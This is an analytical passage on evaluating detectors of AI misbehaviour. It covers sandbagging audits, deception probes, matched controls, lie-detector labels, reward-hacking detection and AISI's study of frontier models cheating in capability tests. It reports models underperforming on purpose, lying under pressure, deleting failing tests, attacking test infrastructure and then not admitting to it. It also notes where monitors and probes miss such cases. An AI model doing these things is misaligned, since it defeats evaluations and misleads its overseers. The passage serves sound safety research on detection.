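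The auditors also gave credences for 21 combinations of a model and a test, four of which had a password gap of at least 10 points. With those four labelled as positives, the same audit has an AUROC of 0.45 before training and 0.81 afterwards. The later figure is much higher than 0.58 because three of the four positives belong to Cedar, which the auditors had caught by then. Neither figure measures the auditors' skill precisely, but the choice of label clearly changes how well they seem to have done.

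The auditors reached one correct verdict on Oak as a whole, but they were wrong about the test where they most strongly suspected sandbagging. Before training, they were 92% confident that Oak sandbagged on BIG-Bench Hard, where it did not, and 75% confident that it sandbagged on the hacking puzzles, where it did.

Oak also shows that a model's label can be a poor guide to its transcripts. Suppose that sandbagging causes Oak to fail 13% of its puzzle attempts, and that each of its four tests in the audit supplies the same number of transcripts. Sandbagging then changes the result in only about 3% of Oak's transcripts. If every Oak transcript counted as positive and every transcript from a benign model as negative, a detector that recognized exactly that 3% would have an AUROC of 0.52. Even if Oak held back on every puzzle, including those it would have failed anyway, the detector's AUROC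 could not exceed 0.625.

The most effective method, which exposed Cedar, was to train a model on one correct answer from a test and see how much its score improved. Tests after the audit found that this training would have raised Oak's score on the puzzles by about 35 points, far more than the password did, so the gain doesn't measure how much a model was sandbagging. The training also added 10 points to Baobab's score on the science test and to the reference model's score on some of the reasoning tasks. A 10-point gain from training therefore can't separate sandbaggers from benign models, even though a 10-point gain from the password is what defines a sandbagger.

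If training on one example restores a sandbagger's full performance, an evaluator who only wants to know what the model can do may not need the label. The researchers recommend such training for measuring what a model can do. In *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, the AI Security Institute's short summary of the audit, they say detection is still worth working on because a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways. Training a model to do well on one test would not reveal that.

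### What the deception probes responded to

The auditors also trained deception probes on instruction pairs like Apollo's. Cedar's probe scores were higher than the reference model's on many tests. Taylor and colleagues later found that Cedar's scores were also higher without the password than with it, and higher than those of the model they had made Cedar from.

Sandbaggers give more wrong answers, so the probes might have been detecting mistakes. The difference remained when Taylor and colleagues controlled for whether each answer was correct, which makes mistakes an unlikely explanation. But Cedar answers fewer questions correctly without the password, probably the easier ones, so correct answers in the two conditions may come from different kinds of question. A stricter comparison would use only questions that Cedar answers correctly both with and without the password. These are never-takers,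 because the sandbagging training doesn't change whether Cedar gets them right. Raised probe scores on these questions would be a response to the installed condition rather than to underperformance.

The tic-tac-toe results are similar. The probes tended to score games that Cedar played correctly as more deceptive than games where it blundered because of sandbagging. If the games were labelled by realized behaviour, a probe with this pattern would have an AUROC below 0.5 within Cedar's own games, even though Cedar's scores are generally higher than the reference model's. Taylor and colleagues call the result confusing. Cedar may represent something about underperforming throughout a game, whether or not it blunders, or the two kinds of game may differ in length or wording. The reversal hardly matters to an auditor judging the whole model, but it would mislead anyone trying to find the games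 that Cedar deliberately played badly.

The probes did not help with Oak, whose probe scores were no higher when it was sandbagging than when it had the password. The auditors were not misled because they had checked their probes by instructing each model to sandbag. Oak's probe scores did not rise as its performance fell, so the auditors disregarded them. Maple's scores seemed suspiciously high compared with those from a small set of ordinary conversations, but the difference disappeared when the researchers later used a larger and more varied set.

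Despite these problems, the probes gave the auditors their best evidence about Cedar before training. The auditors did not trust the probes enough to act on that evidence, and at that stage they declared Cedar the only model fit to deploy.

### Controls with training of their own

In a drug trial, patients may guess from the side effects that they have the real drug, which can change how they feel and what they report. An active placebo prevents this by causing similar side effects without the drug's intended effect. Some trials of older antidepressants used atropine as the placebo because it dries the mouth, as those drugs do.

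Taylor and colleagues also trained models to have habits unrelated to sandbagging. They trained Baobab to overuse double negatives and repeat the options in multiple-choice questions, and Maple to switch languages occasionally. Oak had the same habits as Baobab, so the habits alone could not show which of the two was the sandbagger. Fine-tuning often leaves detectable traces, so without these controls the auditors could have succeeded by flagging every fine-tuned model.

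We can express this with the difference-of-means probe from the earlier derivation. If the organism's training leaves a trace δ₁ and the control's training leaves a trace δ₀, a probe that learns from installed labels points along

(p1 − p0)β + δ₁ − δ₀

An untrained control has no trace, so all of δ₁ remains. A control with the same trace as the organism removes it.

In a practice round, all three benign models were unmodified. The auditors gave them credences of sandbagging of 15%, 15% and 30%, and gave the two actual sandbaggers 49% and 91%, so both sandbaggers ranked above every benign model. In the main audit, before training, every benign model received more than 90%. The odd habits explain only part of this change, since the sandbaggers were also harder to detect and Yew had no trained habits. But the habits did cause false alarms. The deception probes fired on Baobab's double negatives,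 and the auditors noticed this but couldn't correct for it.

An active placebo must not have the effect under study, and Maple may not meet this condition. In one of 3,200 tic-tac-toe transcripts, it wrote as a character who threatened to escape and hunt down his captor. Taylor and colleagues say Maple perhaps shouldn't count as truly benign. Maple is still a valid negative example for a sandbagging detector, but a general misalignment detector would arguably be right to flag this transcript.

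Kane and colleagues' model that always gives safety warnings is a matched control for the organism that omits them. Both learned from the same user prompts, and the four other triggered organisms have controls of the same design. A matched control is meant to make the training itself as similar as possible to the organism's, whereas an active placebo makes the obvious signs of training uninformative.

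These controls changed the interpretation of one result. Kane and colleagues tried ten ways of getting the models to reveal their behaviour, such as starting the reply with "Honestly, the real reason" and letting the model finish. The organisms and the controls appeared to confess at indistinguishable rates. Without the controls, an auditor might have taken an organism's confession as a discovery, even though the same opening words would have produced a similar reply from a model without the behaviour.

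The organism that omits warnings had about twice as much training as its control, so the two are not perfectly matched. It trained on 7,188 examples and the control on 3,594, and both went through their data five times. Adding more well-behaved examples to the control's data would remove this difference.

For the seven AuditBench organisms, Kane and colleagues used the untrained Qwen model as the only control, so the whole trace of training remains in the comparison. In an early version of AuditBench, that trace was easy to see. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 audit transcripts and found 2,240 in which a model had invented the user's next message. All but five came from models that had gone through one of AuditBench's two kinds of training against confession. The cause was a mistake in the training data, which the researchers corrected before retraining the models and repeating their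 experiments. Before the correction, a detector could have distinguished many of these organisms from the untrained model by the invented messages alone, whatever behaviour the organisms were hiding.

The seven organisms might also have taken up the related behaviours more readily because earlier fine-tuning makes a model easier to change in general. Kane and colleagues' five triggered organisms provide some evidence against this. The researchers trained each one on examples of all five behaviours, changing only 5% of the parameters. Four recovered nearly all of their own behaviour but less of the others. Repeating this with the seven AuditBench organisms would give 42 mismatched pairs, in which the organism has been fine-tuned but has no known tendency towards the behaviour in the examples.

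## Behaviour that nobody installed

Ordinary models sometimes lie or cheat although nobody trained or told them to. Because there is no installed intent to record, researchers have to label what the model did. They usually put the model under some pressure, such as a threat or a user with a mistaken opinion, because misbehaviour is otherwise rare.

### Lies defined by a contradiction

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models in 12 settings. They first asked a question neutrally and took the answer as the model's belief. They then asked it again under pressure and treated the new answer as a candidate lie if it contradicted the first. GPT-5 reviewed the candidates alongside the correct answers and other records of each trial, and changed about 25% of the labels.

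The neutral question gives some evidence of what the model believes. GPT-5's instructions, however, are to judge content and not infer intent. It counts a statement as a lie if the statement conflicts with the evidence in the trial or denies an ability the model clearly has, but it does not count honest mistakes.

One person checked GPT-5's verdicts on about ten examples per category and agreed with all ten for sycophancy, nine for sandbagging and seven for unfaithful explanations. Seven out of ten is compatible with a true agreement rate of about 40% to 89%. Hopkins and colleagues say they find it difficult to trust even their best labels. One of their settings is a staged debate in which the model is told to lie, so its results belong with those for instructed models.

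### Answers that change by chance

Before they used GPT-5, Hopkins and colleagues labelled an answer sycophantic if it moved towards the user's view after the user gave an opinion. But answers also change at random, in both directions, so they also counted every random move towards the user as misbehaviour.

Suppose that after the user states an opinion, the model's answer moves towards it on 120 of 1,000 questions and away from it on 80. All 120 moves towards the opinion are labelled sycophancy. If chance moves answers equally often in each direction, about 80 of those are noise and about 40 are real. As with the InterCode hacking puzzles, this subtraction estimates how many cases are real but can't identify which ones.

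The labels were worse for self-sycophancy, in which a model favours a message because the prompt presents it as the model's own. Hopkins and colleagues report 46% instability when GPT-5 reviewed these labels. Two unrelated sets of labels would disagree on 50% of examples if each set were half positive, and on 42% if each were 30% positive. A detector trained on the original labels would have learned little about self-sycophancy.

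Chance also complicates an experiment in *AgentDecept*, the benchmark for models that act through software tools. The researchers chose 24 tasks on which Gemini 3.8 Flash had been deceptive when a notice from someone in authority arrived at the start. When they delayed the notice to turn 2, only 12 of 23 runs were deceptive, although every run received it. A later notice may influence the model's plans less, but the drop may also be partly or wholly due to chance. A model that deceives on a task half the time may well deceive on the run used to select the task and be honest on the next, whenever the notice arrives. The researchers acknowledge that their selection limits what the comparison can show. Rerunning the same tasks with the notice still at the start would measure how much of the drop is due to chance.

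### Detectors that learn the setting

Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 27B to detect whether a transcript contained a lie. They trained it on half of the lie types and tested it on both halves. On the types it was trained on, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the other types it levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than prompting the model without fine-tuning. Training on more kinds of lie together did not help. A much larger model, Qwen3 235B, reached 0.98 to 0.99 with a simple prompt and no fine-tuning.

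They offer three explanations for the failure to transfer:

- The model may not know why it gave its answer. In one setting, examples in the prompt teach it that a star marks the correct option. It then picks a starred wrong option and justifies the choice from the subject matter. If the star's influence is invisible to whatever process writes the explanation, the model is inventing a reason rather than hiding one, and training can't teach it to report the lie.
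- Some labelled lies may be reflexes. A model that is unsure of an answer may change it because the wording of the question tipped the balance, with no aim of misleading anyone.
- The context may change what the model believes. A model playing a company spokesperson may hold different beliefs while in that role, so a contradiction between contexts need not be a lie.

Models detected lies better when asked about another AI's transcript than about their own, which supports the first explanation. Hopkins and colleagues point out that this difference could also arise because a model playing a role avoids breaking character. The second and third explanations, which draw on the arguments of Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, would mean that some of the labels are wrong. Under any of the three, a detector could still do well on familiar lies by recognizing the form of the setting.

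In one chess example, the truthful answer follows a prompt describing a strong chess program, while the lie follows a prompt threatening the model with deletion if it plays too well. A detector could easily separate the two from the prompts alone. The prompt is a confounder here, as patients' health is in as-treated comparisons in clinical trials.

Differences between settings in how often models lie can have the same effect. Every model tested lied in more than 76% of sandbagging scenarios, but in less than about 32% of sycophancy scenarios. If a researcher pooled equal numbers of responses from two settings with lie rates of 76% and 32%, a detector that recognized only the setting would have an AUROC of 0.72. Hopkins and colleagues used equal numbers of lies and truths, but this removes the problem only if each setting also has equal numbers of both.

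Probes have the same difficulty. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested a logistic probe on four kinds of lie told by versions of Mistral Small 3.1. At the deeper of two layers, its AUROC was 0.84 for lies about the model's own identity and 0.13 for denials of hazardous knowledge, which means it ranked the denial as more honest than the truthful answer in almost nine out of ten pairs. When the researchers trained a new probe on half of each test set and scored it on the other half, the AUROC averaged 0.93 across the sets and layers. The activations contain something that separates lies from truths in each set, but it may differ between sets.

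One remedy is to compare good and bad conduct on the same task. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3 8B at programming problems where the model could take shortcuts such as deleting a failing test or printing the expected outputs. They calculated AUROC separately for each of 239 problems and averaged the results, so a detector could not raise its score by recognizing which problems invite cheating. Among their detectors that needed no extra run of the model, the best scored 0.997.

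They also found that "the behaviour occurred" can mean either that the model attempted a shortcut or that the shortcut succeeded. If the model deletes one failing test but another still fails, it has attempted a shortcut without succeeding. On problems where the model could edit the tests, detectors trained only on successful shortcuts had AUROCs of 0.13 to 0.65 for detecting attempts, and most were worse than chance. Detectors trained on attempts scored 0.96 or more. The successes were also a poor training set because they were few, and 80% of those in the test data came from three problems.

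### A probe that reads another model's transcripts

AgentDecept puts models under pressure in 477 variants of everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase or cleaning up an inbox. The pressure may come from a notice, a corrupted file or a limit on searches. The researchers replayed the finished transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on its activations, so the probes did not read the activations of the models that did the tasks. Gemini models wrote the test transcripts.

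A probe of this kind can detect signs that a reader of the transcript might notice, such as a report of success after a failed command. This makes it useful for models whose activations are not available. Its success is not evidence that Gemini represents its own deception internally, because the probe can't detect anything in Gemini's activations that didn't affect the transcript.

The probe for explicit false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 deceptive and 295 other transcripts. The table shows how many deceptive transcripts it caught at different thresholds, alongside a combined detector that also looks for concealment and evasive wording:

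| False alarms allowed, as a share of neutral turns | False claims caught (of 37) | Any deception caught (of 39) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 (18.9%) | 7 (17.9%) |
| 2% | 21 (56.8%) | 14 (35.9%) |
| 5% | 37 (100%) | 29 (74.4%) |

A detector can have a high AUROC and a detection rate of only 18.9% because the AUROC covers every threshold, while a strict limit on false alarms lets it flag only the highest scores. The detection rate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 34%.

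The AUROC also shows that false alarms are concentrated in a few transcripts. At the strictest threshold, 81.1% of the deceptive transcripts score too low to be flagged. Any non-deceptive transcript that is flagged scores higher than all of these, so if a share x of the non-deceptive transcripts are flagged, the AUROC is at most 1 − 0.811x. With an AUROC of 0.979, x is at most about 2.6%, far below the 15% we calculated earlier by assuming that false alarms were independent. The probe is therefore more useful for screening whole transcripts than that calculation suggested.

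The labels still come from a judge that could see which category of pressure each task belonged to, although the researchers hid the details of the pressure from it. If the category influenced the judge's verdicts, a probe could score well partly by recognizing the category.

### Cheating in capability tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied misbehaviour in tests that were not designed to provoke it. In its cybersecurity evaluations, a model has to find a hidden string by hacking into a simulated system, within stated limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as an action outside the task's scope or against its rules that serves as a shortcut to the goal. Examples include searching the internet for the solution and attacking the computer that runs the test. The models were not prompted to cheat, and calling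 an action cheating doesn't imply that the model meant to deceive anyone.

A language model read each run's reasoning and actions, and labelled both the whole run and individual actions. All five models that AISI tested attempted to cheat. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the rates were:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
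| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

AISI calls these rates lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cheating. Researchers had revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives and estimated its misses from examples that people found by hand. But the measured rate is a lower bound only if the monitor misses more cheating runs than it wrongly flags honest ones. If 14% of runs involved cheating and the monitor caught 90% of them, it would miss 1.4% of all runs. A false-positive rate above about 1.6% on honest runs would then make the measured rate too high.

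The models did not reliably admit to cheating when researchers asked about their conduct, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some acknowledged the action but said it was allowed, which may have been a real misunderstanding. The models' written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

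Cheating rates also depend on the tasks. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, found a higher detected cheating rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. In AISI's tests, however, GPT-5.4 had a slightly higher rate than Sol. METR also found that its estimate of Sol's abilities depended heavily on how it treated the detected cheating attempts.

Smith and colleagues see some advantages in studying conduct like this. A model's actions can reveal more about its beliefs than a conversation does, and a detector that must find specific misbehaviour in current models is unlikely to succeed by accident. They also warn that natural cases can be at least as hard to interpret as constructed ones, because they have more possible explanations. A model that edits a test to make it pass, for example, may simply have learned that this earns a reward.

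### Cases that the behaviour label misses

AISI's 67 flagged GPT-5.4 runs would make useful test data for another detector, but they include only cheating that the monitor caught. Suppose the monitor finds 80% of all cheating, its flags are correct, and a new detector catches 90% of those cases. The detector's true-positive rate over all cheating could be anywhere from 72% to 92%, depending on how many of the monitor's missed cases it catches. The rate is likely to be near the lower end if the detector and monitor rely on the same visible signs.

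A model that has not yet misbehaved is a different problem, because the judge has made no mistake. In AgentDecept, Claude Opus 5 had no deceptive runs among 472 with a clear verdict. If the runs were independent, its true rate on such tasks would probably be below about 0.6%, but this is weak evidence about other kinds of tasks. The bird-labs organism promotes its company only to enterprise customers, so it would also have shown no misbehaviour with free customers. Scoring against realized behaviour would have counted any flag on those conversations as a false alarm.

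Model organisms provide positive examples of this kind because their training is recorded. But it is hard to know whether a detector that works on them will also work on ordinary models.

### Carrying results from organisms to ordinary models

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they want to apply a trial's result to patients who were not in it. They call this transporting the effect. Clark and colleagues developed a method for transporting the effect on compliers, which weights trial participants by how likely they are to comply and how closely they resemble the new population. In addition to the usual assumptions for estimating a complier effect, it requires that:

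- Patients with the same recorded characteristics are equally likely to comply in the trial and in the new population.
- Compliers with the same characteristics have the same average outcomes in both places.
- The trial includes patients like those in the new population.

They applied the method to the programme for frequent users of American health services. Among trial patients who engaged with the programme, it raised the share readmitted to hospital within 180 days by an estimated 6.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.5 to 13.4). For similar patients at a health centre in the Midwest, the estimate was 8.7 points, but the interval included zero (−3.5 to 20.9). The centre's records also lacked data on several characteristics related to engagement, including housing and social support.

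For a detector, the quantity to transport is the true-positive rate. If we sort misbehaviour into kinds, the calculation is

rate in ordinary models = sum over kinds of (share of ordinary misbehaviour of that kind × detection rate for organisms of that kind)

Suppose a detector catches 90% of misbehaviour in organisms trained on demonstrations and 40% in organisms trained by a subtler method. On a benchmark where 80% of the misbehaviour is of the first kind and 20% is of the second, it catches 80% overall. If only 10% of ordinary misbehaviour resembles the first kind and the rest resembles the second, the expected rate is 45%. If some resembles neither, the expected rate can't be calculated from these organisms, however they are weighted.

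Researchers don't need to carry the false-positive rate over from model organisms in the same way, because they can run the detector on ordinary transcripts and count the flags. When misbehaviour is rare, the false-positive rate can't be much higher than the share of transcripts flagged, so nobody has to label them. This works for a detector of realized behaviour, but not for one that looks for a hidden disposition, because nobody knows how many ordinary models have one.

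The calculation would have to include, among other things, how each organism was trained. Szablewski and colleagues trained 61 organisms with seven methods, and adjusted the training so that organisms with the same behaviour showed it at similar rates. When they used activation oracles to identify the behaviour, accuracy still varied widely with the training method, the behaviour and the original model.

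They also trained clean models on the outputs of existing organisms, a process called distillation. The oracles were right 41.1% of the time for the original organisms but only 16.3% for the distilled ones. This may be because the original training texts have an unnatural style, which leaves a trace that the distilled models don't inherit. Organisms that acquired their behaviour during a realistic stage of chat training were also often harder to interpret. Mixing in unrelated data, which had weakened the trace in earlier experiments, had no consistent effect. Across eight comparisons, accuracy fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and barely changed in four.

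These organisms have only about a billion parameters and harmless habits, so the percentages may not apply to larger models. The result is still evidence against treating organisms and ordinary models as interchangeable once their expression rates match. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, training on preferences between pairs of answers kept organisms closer to the original model than training on demonstrations did. They recommend also checking that an organism keeps its original abilities and that its reasoning and activations look natural. These checks make the comparison more plausible, but two models can match on every measure and still differ in how the behaviour arises.

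When ordinary misbehaviour is common enough to collect, researchers can test directly whether detectors carry over to it. Most of Jiang and colleagues' data came from prompts that told the model to pass the tests "by any means necessary". For 125 problems on which the model could not edit the tests, they removed this permission from the prompt and collected 4,000 new attempts, of which only 37 (0.9%) contained shortcuts. With their thresholds unchanged, the detectors caught between 70% and 87% of these and flagged 0.1% to 0.4% of the honest attempts. A detector that caught 27 of the 37 would have raised about four false alarms.

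This is encouraging, but the model and the problems were the same as before, and the 37 shortcuts came from only ten problems. Transfer to a different set of programming tasks was less predictable. Among the detectors that read activations during generation, the one that had done best in cross-validation on the original training data had an AUROC of only 0.634 on the new tasks. An alternative that had not been selected scored 0.917.
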